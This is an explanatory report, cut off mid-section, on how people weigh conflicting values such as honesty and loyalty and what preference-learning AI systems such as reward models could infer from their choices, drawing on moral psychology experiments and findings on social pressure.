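# How people resolve conflicts among their own values, and what AI systems that learn preferences should model

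## What is a conflict among one's own values, and why does it matter to a system that learns preferences?

People often face value conflicts, situations in which they cannot fully satisfy two of their own values at once. Suppose someone's old friend, a former colleague whose work was poor, asks them for a job reference. A candid letter would probably keep the friend from getting the job, but a warm one would mislead the employer. The writer cares about both honesty and loyalty, and asks an AI assistant to help draft the letter.

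The letter the writer sends is a resolution, meaning the choice or judgment that settles a person's value conflict, whether or not they reasoned about it. The letter is also evidence for a preference learner, which is an AI system, or part of one, that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words. If the assistant contains a preference learner, it may infer from a warm letter that this user wants warm letters. But people settle such conflicts partly by weighing their values and partly under the influence of audiences and groups, so the writer may have chosen warmth only because the friend was going to read the letter. The right inference in that case depends on how people reach their resolutions and which ones they would want an assistant to act on.

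### Values and the conflicts between them

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or honouring across many situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies hundreds of studies. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a life. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport or in politics, and with family, friends or strangers. Wanting a particular letter finished by Friday is a preference but hardly a value.

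Schwartz arranges values in a circle, where those on opposite sides, such as power and concern for all people, tend to conflict. One of his older questionnaires treats both honesty and loyalty as parts of benevolence, which is care for people one is often in contact with. When Schwartz and colleagues mapped answers to that questionnaire so that related items lay close together, honesty fell beside helpfulness and forgiveness, while loyalty to friends lay a little apart, nearer to conformity. The conflict in the reference letter is therefore between two neighbouring values, and a person can face a hard conflict without holding any values that are opposed in general.

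Whether two values conflict depends on the situation. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, define this formally. An act in a given situation can raise a value, lower it or leave it unchanged, and two values conflict, relative to that act and situation, when the act raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a shopper who values both frugality and quality. Buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 rather than a sturdy wooden one for $200 serves frugality but sets back quality. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both, so the conflict disappears even though the shopper's values haven't changed. Similarly, a candid letter about a friend who had worked well would serve both honesty and loyalty. A list of a person's values is therefore not enough to tell which of them will conflict. The definition is slightly too narrow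 for the reference-letter case, because a lukewarm letter might serve each value a little and so not count as a conflict, even though the writer still couldn't satisfy both in full.

Schwartz (2022) observes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. He also notes that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, rather than in a single act. The writer might send a candid letter and then spend two evenings helping the friend prepare for interviews. An observer who saw only the letter would badly underestimate the writer's loyalty.

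### Preferences, revealed and stated

A preference ranks options, and values are among the reasons for the ranking. An observer infers a revealed preference from what a person chooses, and a stated preference from what the person says they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that both can mislead. Inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about how rational the chooser is. People who are asked directly may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them. The writer of the warm letter may well tell a colleague that references ought to be frank, and it isn't obvious whether the letter or the remark is the better guide to what the writer prefers.

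People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of their own preferences should prevail. For example, the writer may wish that honesty prevailed more often in cases like this one. Franklin and colleagues think that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

### How preference learners work

The best-known preference learner is the reward model, which developers use to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the process. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability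 that a person will prefer one answer to the other. Each answer has a 50% chance if the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance if they differ by one point. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Annotators combine helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity in a single judgment, and as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains, the model receives only that judgment, with no breakdown. It may then learn superficial patterns, such as favoring long or polite answers. Some developers ask annotators to rate how much better the winning answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, which might hint that an annotator was torn. According to Lambert, most then reduce the ratings to a win or loss. Meta used the size of the preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

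Suppose two annotators each compare a candid reference letter for a friend with a warm one. For the first, candour adds 5 points for honesty and subtracts 4 for loyalty. For the second, who cares little about either value, it adds 1 point for honesty and subtracts nothing for loyalty. The candid letter comes out one point ahead for both, so both choose it about 73% of the time and their comparisons look alike. Now suppose the friend desperately needs the job, which doubles the loyalty penalty. The first annotator's total for the candid letter falls to minus 3, and they choose it only about 5% of the time, while the second still chooses it about 73% of the time. A reward model trained only on the earlier choices would have no basis for predicting this difference.

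Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it as suited to tasks where people can show what they want, as a good driver can, but struggle to write it down as a formula. Imitation learning copies the recorded behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behaviour and then trains a system to pursue that reward. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply the idea to language models by training a simple classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the model's own answers using a small set of features. The result serves as an explicit reward. The features describe finished responses, so if the demonstrations were reference letters, the drafts the writer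 discarded would not be among them.

A personal assistant has more evidence to learn from, because its user talks to it. It can use the user's instructions, edits and accepted drafts. Developers can also collect implicit signals; Lambert mentions closing a tab and asking a language model the same question again. A user who is writing a reference may reveal the conflict by admitting to the assistant that the friend was hopeless at the job and that admitting it feels awful. But many users will type only that they need a warm reference for a former colleague. The assistant then sees only how the user resolved the conflict, much as a reward model would.

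Some researchers collect more than the choice itself. In the data for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain their judgments in writing. These labels come close to recording both a conflict between discretion and usefulness and its outcome. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) attaches a set of value perspectives to each comparison, so the same text can score differently depending on which values are considered. Labels like these help identify which values were at stake, but they don't show whether the annotator would have chosen differently if nobody were watching.

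More data of the usual kind would not fill the gap if Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues are right in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines these evaluations into a ranking where possible, and finally acts. A utility function, the standard mathematical summary of preferences, can represent the ranking but not the person's reasons for trading one value against another. They also doubt that decisions alone carry enough information to reconstruct the earlier stages, and they suggest language models' grasp of words like "helpful" as an additional source of information.

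### Social pressure and social values

A resolution is socially driven if the person would have resolved the conflict differently had they expected no approval or disapproval from an audience or group. In the case of the letter, the question is whether the writer would have written it differently if there were no chance of anybody thinking better or worse of them, with everything else unchanged, including the letter's effect on the friend's prospects.

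Institutions already act on a guess about the answer. The University of Colorado Boulder's *LOR Confidentiality Considerations*, advice for students who need letters of recommendation, explains that professional schools generally prefer letters the applicant has given up the right to read, because the schools assume these are more candid. That assumption isn't evidence of what letter-writers do, but it implies that some letters are warm for social reasons. Confidentiality also keeps the letter only from the applicant. The employer still reads it and may think poorly of someone who recommended a bad worker, so an audience can also push a writer towards honesty.

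Caring about other people is different from caring about what they think, though the two are easy to confuse. A writer who would send the warm letter even if the friend could never learn of it is acting on loyalty. Loyalty is a social value in the sense that it concerns another person, but this resolution is not socially driven, because the writer's loyalty doesn't depend on an audience. Another writer, who would switch to candour if the letter became confidential, was moved by the expectation that the friend would be angry.

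Whether fear of that anger is itself a value depends on the person. The 19 values of Schwartz and colleagues include being a dependable member of one's group, but also "face", which they define partly as "maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation". Another is a form of conformity that means not upsetting or harming others, which they think is motivated mainly by avoiding negative social reactions. Their analysis of data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported treating the 19 as distinct. Respondents rated how much they resembled a described person, so the result shows that people recognise face as one of their own goals, but can't show that it decided any particular choice. Dreading the friend's disapproval expresses a value for a writer who protects their good name in most parts of life, but was only pressure for one who gave in once and was annoyed with themselves afterwards.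 Both would have written differently if unobserved, so the counterfactual test can't distinguish them. A learner would need more information to treat them differently, such as their meta-preferences.

### What a learner could do with such a resolution

People do not settle these conflicts the same way each time. Franklin and colleagues observe that the outcome often depends on the details of the situation, the social environment and how the issue is presented, yet people still seem to want their ethics to be consistent. They classify this wish as a third-order preference because it concerns how a person's meta-preferences should fit together. They are calling for research and report no experiment of their own, drawing instead on earlier work about decision-making, survey questions and moral learning. Their examples are also unfamiliar dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, in which a person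 must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. People may well be more consistent when they face the same conflict often, as a manager who writes thirty references a year does.

A real inconsistency in a person's choices is hard for a learner to resolve. The same writer may be warm in a letter that the friend will see and blunt on a confidential tick-box form. Averaging the two produces a stance the writer never took. To make the record consistent, the learner has to set aside one of the choices, and it can't determine which from the choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that learning a single reward function for a person assumes preferences that are fixed, complete, and independent of context and company. Appealing to idealised preferences, meaning what the writer would want with full information, time to reflect and no pressure, introduces a standard that the writer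 may not share.

A preference learner might handle a socially driven resolution in three ways. It can reproduce the resolution, taking the warm letter as what the writer wants and making the next one warm too. It can correct the resolution, estimating what the writer would have chosen under better conditions, such as without the friend as a reader, and drafting that letter instead. Or it can set the resolution aside, treating the letter as no evidence either way of what the writer wants, and rely on other evidence or ask the writer.

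## Do people weigh their values against each other, or does one value win outright?

Adding up points for honesty and loyalty, as in the example of the two annotators, assumes that enough loyalty can always make up for some dishonesty. But a person may instead treat honesty as a rule that nothing can outweigh. Someone who would never mislead an employer will write a candid letter even when the friend's need is so great that the points favour a warm one. Psychologists have tested these two possibilities mainly with life-and-death dilemmas, in which one value forbids harming a person and another favours saving as many people as possible.

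### Greene's two processes

According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's well-known dual-process theory, moral values don't simply add up. The theory grew out of two dilemmas described in *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of psychological theories. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, yet most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

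Greene attributes the difference to two mental processes. The thought of pushing a man sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which produces the deontological judgment (one that reflects duties and rights) that the act is wrong. Controlled reasoning about the number of lives produces the utilitarian judgment that one death is better than five. Flipping a switch sets off a much weaker emotional reaction, so the utilitarian judgment prevails. The philosopher Guy Kahane notes in *On the Wrong Track* that the theory makes separate claims about the sources of deontological and utilitarian judgments, and that evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

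Cushman and Greene (2012), in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, proposed that philosophical dilemmas resist resolution because some moral reactions act as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences". A person who is both hungry and tired can weigh one want against the other, but can't exchange an absolute demand for a quantity of something else. On their account, a person facing such a dilemma swings between two extreme answers, and nothing in between feels right. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test.

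Many early experiments tested speed. If deontological judgments are automatic and utilitarian ones take effort, people in a hurry should give fewer utilitarian answers. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues put four dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases, to over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some answered under time pressure or while doing a distracting mental task, but neither condition changed their judgments. Most earlier experiments had suggested an effect, but often with small samples. Two by Suter and Hertwig, for example, had 67 and 80 participants. Greene now accepts that neither kind of judgment is reliably faster, but he still maintains that distinct processes produce them, partly because patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have impaired emotional responses, make far more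 utilitarian judgments.

How quickly people decide can't show whether they trade one value for another, though, and neither can their answer to a trolley problem. A trolley problem offers only two options, so a person who weighs the values and a person who follows an absolute rule must both choose an extreme. The pairwise comparisons used to train reward models have the same limitation.

### A dilemma with room for compromise

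Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, ran the test that Cushman and Greene had asked for. In the dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B and must decide how to end the war. Conventional fighting kills soldiers on both sides. Bombing kills civilians but brings a quicker surrender, which saves soldiers. Country A can also combine the two. In the introductory version, 6 million soldiers will die if country A never bombs, and almost none will die if bombing kills 4 million civilians. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers.

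The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016 and told them to answer with what they felt was morally right. Each subject judged 21 scenarios twice, under two descriptions of the war, called frames. In the baseline frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other frame, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Across the scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved per civilian sacrificed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Fifteen scenarios included intermediate options, while six offered only the extremes.

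Most subjects (71%) chose an intermediate option in at least one frame, sparing some civilians but not all. If the prohibition on killing civilians were non-negotiable, they would have either spared every civilian or decided by the number of lives saved and spared none. Stray clicks can't explain the compromises, because 85% of the people who compromised within a frame did so at least three times. On average, subjects also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

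Subjects also responded sensibly to consent, sacrificing more civilians when the civilians supported the war and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues counted an answer as incoherent if the change of frame led a subject to shift deaths towards the unwilling side. 69% of subjects never gave such an answer. Among simulated subjects that reproduced the average response to the numbers but otherwise answered at random, fewer than 1% never did.

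### Consistency as evidence of weighing

A subject might compromise because they had weighed civilians' lives against soldiers' lives, or because they were unsure and picked something in the middle. To tell these apart, Guzmán and colleagues used a test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which checks whether a series of choices could all come from one ranking of the options.

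Suppose a woman must choose between sparing 2 million civilians and saving 4 million soldiers, written (2, 4), or sparing 1 million civilians and saving 8 million soldiers, written (1, 8). She picks (2, 4). She must also prefer (2, 4) to (1, 7), because (1, 7) is worse than the (1, 8) she turned down. She is then offered (2, 5) or (1, 7), and she picks (1, 7). Since (2, 5) is better than (2, 4), she now ranks (1, 7) above (2, 4), which contradicts her earlier choice. She gave up saving 4 million soldiers to spare another million civilians, then refused to give up saving 2 million for the same gain. The axiom rules out such contradictions, including ones that emerge only through a chain of several choices.

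With 21 scenarios, a subject could commit up to 152 violations. Simulated subjects who responded at random had a median of 61, and those who tracked the average response to the numbers had a median of 45. Among the real subjects, 71% had no violations in the baseline frame. This figure is a little inflated, because anyone who picks the same extreme in all 21 scenarios automatically has none. Among compromisers, who could not pass this way, 59% had no violations in the baseline frame and 92% had seven or fewer.

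Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a moral trade-off system. One part weighs the conflicting values and ranks every conceivable outcome by how right it feels, a second represents which outcomes are available, and a third picks the highest-ranked available outcome. They think this all happens outside awareness, because a subject reasoning deliberately to stay consistent might have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes.

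That last step is weaker than the rest, because a simple rule can also satisfy the axiom. Someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would never contradict themselves, and would behave exactly as if they were maximising the product of the two numbers. (The rounded options in the experiment didn't always include the exact halfway point.) On average, subjects did respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian, which someone following this rule wouldn't do, but that average combines people who compromised with people who switched between extremes. The results therefore show that most people's judgments in this dilemma fit a stable trade-off between two values, but it is less certain how people arrive at those judgments.

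### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated the trade-off itself. They averaged the subjects' answers to each scenario and fitted a "rightness function", which assigns a score to every outcome. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the score is

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours civilians. The elasticity σ measures how strongly the answer responds to changes in the exchange rate between civilians and soldiers. In the baseline frame, α was 0.61 and σ was 1.99. When σ is 2, the function simplifies to √(αc) + √((1−α)s). Because of the square roots, each additional survivor in a group adds less than the one before, so a mixture can score higher than either extreme.

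One scenario has 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians, and each civilian death saves two soldiers. Subjects chose among four options, which the simplified function with α at 0.61 scores as follows.

| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Total deaths (millions) | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.53 |

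If any mixture were available, the best one would be where sparing one more civilian adds exactly as much rightness as losing the extra soldiers takes away. Writing k for the number of soldiers saved per civilian, this happens when

c/s = (α/(1−α)) · k^(−σ)

Here α/(1−α) is 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56, and dividing it by 2² gives 0.39. In the best outcome, A therefore spares 0.39 civilians for each soldier saved. Since the scenario requires that s = 6 − 2c, A spares about 1.3 million civilians and saves about 3.4 million soldiers. In total, 4.3 million people die, compared with 3 million under the strictly utilitarian option and 6 million if A spares every civilian.

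When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80 while σ barely moved, at 1.88. The best outcome in the same scenario then spares about 2.1 million civilians and saves 1.9 million soldiers. When the civilians supported the war, α fell to 0.49, close to equal weight. In this report's terms, the importance of each value in the situation changed between frames, though the subjects' values may not have.

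With an α of 0.61, one civilian is worth about 1.25 soldiers in the fitted function when equal numbers of each survive, not 1.56, which is the ratio of the weights. The rate changes as the numbers become less equal. The function summarises the group and doesn't describe any particular subject. If 44% of people always spared every civilian and the other 56% always spared none, their average answer in this scenario would look like a compromise, though nobody had made one. The evidence that individuals weigh their values comes from their own compromises and their consistency.

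### Greene's reply

Greene replied in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can ...* (2023), arguing mainly that his theory leaves room for compromise. He said the theory is consistent with people responding to moral incentives, such as the number of lives at stake, and cited his earlier work on how the brain combines emotional reactions with assessments of outcomes.

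In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had not addressed their central finding. They had shown that people make mutually consistent compromises, whereas merely responding to incentives produces dozens of violations of consistency. They added that the work Greene cited measured how acceptable people found extreme options, so it doesn't predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice when intermediate options are available.

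Cosmides and colleagues have the stronger argument on consistency. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a dual-process theory that allows an emotional reaction and a count of lives to combine into one judgment is a theory of how people weigh values. The war dilemma refutes the stronger claim that the demand not to kill bystanders can never give way by degrees.

### Values that people refuse to trade

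People may not be willing to trade every value for every other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls values "sacred" when a community treats them as beyond comparison with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, usually money, and people tend to be outraged that anyone would consider it. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, and people tend to accept that somebody has to make it. The war dilemma is tragic because it sets lives against lives. The writer of the reference letter might struggle with the decision and then soften the letter out of loyalty, yet be insulted if the friend offered $200 to do it.

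Some people refuse trade-offs even within a single kind of good. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, describes an experiment by Ritov and Baron in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. Participants who thought killing fish was impermissible, however great the benefits, had what Baron calls a protected value. They were less willing to open the dam, and some wouldn't cause the loss of even one species to save the 20.

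Bartels suspected that such refusals were less rigid than they looked, since people who cherish something presumably care what happens to it. He asked participants to evaluate policy decisions that harmed a resource to prevent a greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When participants judged one decision on its own, those who endorsed rules against harm were less likely to approve of doing harm. When they saw both decisions side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, and the difference between doing and allowing harm no longer mattered. Bartels argues that people apply a rule or count consequences depending on whether something draws their attention to the act or to its consequences.

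If that is right, whether people treat a value as protected depends partly on how they are asked. If an assistant asks whether it may bend the truth in a friend's reference, the writer will think of a rule about lying. If it instead shows two drafts and notes how each is likely to affect the friend and the employer, the writer will do something closer to weighing. It isn't obvious which answer better reflects the writer's own values.

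Some subjects in the war dilemma experiment may also have followed absolute rules. Across both frames, 367 subjects (21%) chose the same extreme in every scenario. Guzmán and colleagues point out that a rightness function that gives soldiers no weight would produce the same answers as an absolute rule against killing civilians. So would a function that gives civilians a very large but finite weight, at least up to seven soldiers per civilian, the highest rate in the experiment. Only higher stakes could distinguish people who would sacrifice civilians to save enough soldiers from people who never would, and a preference learner will rarely see a user's choices at such stakes.

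### The same question on another day

The war experiment took about 15 minutes, so it shows only that its subjects were consistent within a single sitting. Guzmán and colleagues say the mind builds a rightness function for one situation and then discards it. The experiment did not test whether people would build the same function a week later.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order to make them harder to recognise.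 The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

For each pair, the researchers measured how often a person gave their own most common answer. The average was at least 99% on three pairs that nearly everybody judged alike, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs. Accidental answers probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler patients, participants gave their usual answer about 90% of the time on the one truly controversial pair.

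Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these rates suggest. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about a quarter of the time. A developer who asks a hard moral question once and treats the answer as settled risks that the person would answer differently if asked again.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people and 89% for models of a simulated decision-maker that followed fixed rules. On this measure, people agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agree with a stranger, although many of the possible pairs are easy enough that almost anyone would agree on them.

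Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each participant gave to each patient, and found that answers to the controversial pairs were less stable when the two priorities were nearly equal. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, which is evidence against carelessness as the cause. The instability on close calls fits the idea that people weigh their values against each other. In the war scenario above, the two middle options scored 1.99 and 2.03, and raising the weight on civilians from 0.61 to 0.67 would reverse their order. Small shifts in attention or mood could easily change the weight that much. But people who are indifferent between two patients would also vary their answers, even if their values never changed. The study didn't establish what caused the reversals, and Boerstler and colleagues mention the people around a participant as one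 possible influence they hadn't measured.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used the same kind of question with eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when there were more advantages and disadvantages to weigh between the two.

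Keswani and colleagues then looked for patterns in how people changed. The steadiest group, 147 people, relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. Another 153 changed both their answers and the apparent importance of the features from session to session. The researchers can't tell from the choices why people changed. Those who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they care about, or they may just be tired. A preference learner ought to follow changes that come from working out one's values and ignore changes that come from fatigue. Models trained on a person's answers also made errors 16 percentage points more often for the group of 153 than for the steadiest group.

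In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), also about kidneys, some participants changed their minds while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then realized that they might indicate quality of life and began to consider them. Two others revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Their choices alone would make these people look erratic, though each had a reason for the change.

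### From hypothetical dilemmas to real ones

Most people never have to allocate a kidney or end a war, so Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary dilemmas in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They labelled about 5,000 posts by hand and trained a model to classify the rest into 29 types of dilemma, allowing several types per post. In 44% of posts, the writer had done or wanted to do something that the other person in a relationship disapproved of. In 24%, the writer had failed to do what the other person in a relationship expected, and 14% concerned the harm or offence of telling the truth. Commenters were harshest about forms of dishonesty, such as cheating and misrepresentation.

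The conflict between honesty and loyalty in the reference letter is therefore much closer to common experience than a trolley problem is. A survey of 510 people, selected to match the US population, found similar dilemmas, so they aren't unique to Reddit. But people chose to write the posts for strangers, and the commenters were judging somebody else. The data show which dilemmas trouble people, but not how the commenters would act in the same position.

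Answers to outlandish dilemmas may not carry over to ordinary life. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes the worry that people may think in unusual ways when a scenario is far from anything they know. It also reports some reassurance from earlier work, in which people still judged the switch and footbridge versions differently when the harms were lost jobs, income or property instead of deaths. But those scenarios were also hypothetical.

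In an experiment with 208 participants, Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018), in *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a real choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and diverting it to a single mouse. Participants didn't know that the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas failed to predict what they did, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. A separate group of 83 people only imagined the choice. They were twice as likely to let the five mice take the shock as the people who faced it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*.

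One weakness of that comparison is that it used judgments about human deaths to predict behaviour towards mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* came closer to a like-for-like test, reporting two later studies in which 794 participants decided who would receive a painful but safe electric shock. Two people working with the experimenters would receive it unless the participant redirected it to a third. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Dries Bostyn, one of the researchers, explains that participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and that to redirect the shock they had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder.

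This time, hypothetical answers did predict behaviour to some extent. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes the link as moderate, and Bostyn, writing for general readers, calls it "very modest". Physical proximity to the potential victims had no significant effect on the choice, which is surprising if people are reluctant to harm because being close to the victim triggers a strong emotional reaction.

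Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". A learner that described the options only as one shock or two would record a reversal, although the participant may have cared about fairness throughout. Other participants thought that two people in pain at least had each other, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A rightness function with only two terms leaves out these considerations.

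People's answers and conduct differ partly because they address different questions. Guzmán and colleagues asked what felt morally right, and they expect such judgments to influence behaviour but not determine it. A person can sincerely judge that one shock is better than two and still be unable to walk across the room and press the button. Participants in the laboratory also acted in front of an experimenter and the people they might hurt, while people answering the hypothetical questions did not. A user's answer to an imagined dilemma gives a preference learner reasonable evidence of which considerations the user recognises, but only weak evidence of what the user will do in a real one.

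## How much does being watched change which value wins?

Being watched can change how people settle a dilemma because observers judge their character by what they choose. People know this and adjust their answers to make the impression they want. The writer of the reference letter may expect the friend to take candour as coldness and the employer to take warmth as poor judgment. Psychologists have tested each part of this explanation, mostly with trolley-style dilemmas.

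### What observers infer from a resolution

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told American participants how another person had answered the footbridge dilemma. They then played a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to pass to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that sum, and the partner decides how much to return. In a version with real money and 144 participants, people passed 59% of their money to a partner who had refused to push the man and 40% to one who had approved of pushing him.

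In a later experiment with 740 participants, the refuser's advantage was 1.42 standard deviations in ratings of morality but only 0.31 in money passed. This advantage also depended on the dilemma. In the switch case, participants trusted both kinds of partner with about the same amount of money, and 64% preferred to play with the one who would divert the trolley. Everett and colleagues suggest that pushing the man treats his body as a tool, so refusing signals respect for other people. Participants rated a partner who approved of pushing as less immoral if the partner had found the decision very difficult, but they didn't pass that partner significantly more money.

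*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one replication of this work, which succeeded. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) added another dilemma and also found that their 953 participants preferred people who refused to sacrifice someone. They then tested a conflict closer to the reference letter, in which a woman could help either a relative or a larger number of strangers. Participants thought that someone who favoured the relative was much more loyal and would make a better friend or spouse, but a worse political leader. Whether a choice makes a good impression can therefore depend on the audience.

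Observers also favour people who agree with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analysed trust games played by 930 people, using variations on a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital. Participants who would sacrifice one person to save several passed about 2.7 more credits out of ten to a partner who agreed with them than to one who refused. Those who would refuse passed about 1.5 more to a fellow refuser. Most participants favoured the sacrifice, so on average partners who accepted it were trusted more. The main study used only one basic dilemma, but the same pattern appeared in a pilot study of the footbridge dilemma. Everett and colleagues (2016), however, found no such preference among the minority who approved of pushing the man. Together, these results suggest that observers draw conclusions about people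 from their answers to dilemmas, but do not always place more trust in those who refuse to do harm.

Those conclusions can be wrong. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* reports that people overestimated how trustworthy refusers would be with real money. But an inaccurate signal can still influence behaviour, as long as people believe others pay attention to it.

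### What people expect others to think

Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, tested whether people know how their moral answers look to others. Rom's dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (2017), describes the seven studies in full. In one, participants said whether they would kill a crying baby to save a group of people, then predicted how warm others would rate them on a seven-point scale. Those who refused to kill the baby expected a rating of 5.06, and those who accepted expected 3.40. When participants imagined that an error had made others think they had given the opposite answer, the pattern reversed: refusers expected 2.94 and accepters 4.42. Participants were therefore predicting how their answer would look to others, not reporting how warm they felt.

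The same gap in expected warmth appeared among 131 German students who read a wider range of dilemmas. Participants also tended to expect that accepting harm would make them look more competent, but this difference was smaller and less consistent. In another of the studies, 401 people rated a student who had answered the crying-baby dilemma. They rated him 1.17 points less warm and 0.41 points more competent when he accepted the killing.

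People have reason to care about these impressions. Pagliaro, Ellemers and colleagues (2016), in *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, asked 126 students how their group would treat them if they behaved immorally or incompetently. The students expected more rejection for immorality. In a second study, 299 students rated the importance of being honest, sincere and trustworthy at 7.39 out of 9, and the importance of others seeing them that way at 7.76. Pagliaro and colleagues didn't test the difference, but the students rated reputation about as important as the virtues themselves.

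### Changing the answer to suit the audience

Three of Rom and Conway's studies tested whether people use this knowledge. In the first, students believed they were in a study of either emotional or logical ability. In the second, participants imagined interviewing for a job as a military doctor, and the advertisement emphasised either sensitivity to patients or toughness and skill. In the third, they imagined interviewing for a scholarship from a foundation that prized either warmth or competence.

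In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, Jin and Peng (2021) made the interview more realistic. In the third of their four studies, 71 Chinese students prepared for a mock interview to become either a receptionist at a mental health centre or a restaurant manager. They believed their pay depended on their performance, but the researchers set it at random. After describing their plans for the job, the students answered three dilemmas. The fourth study repeated the procedure with 64 new students and only the footbridge dilemma.

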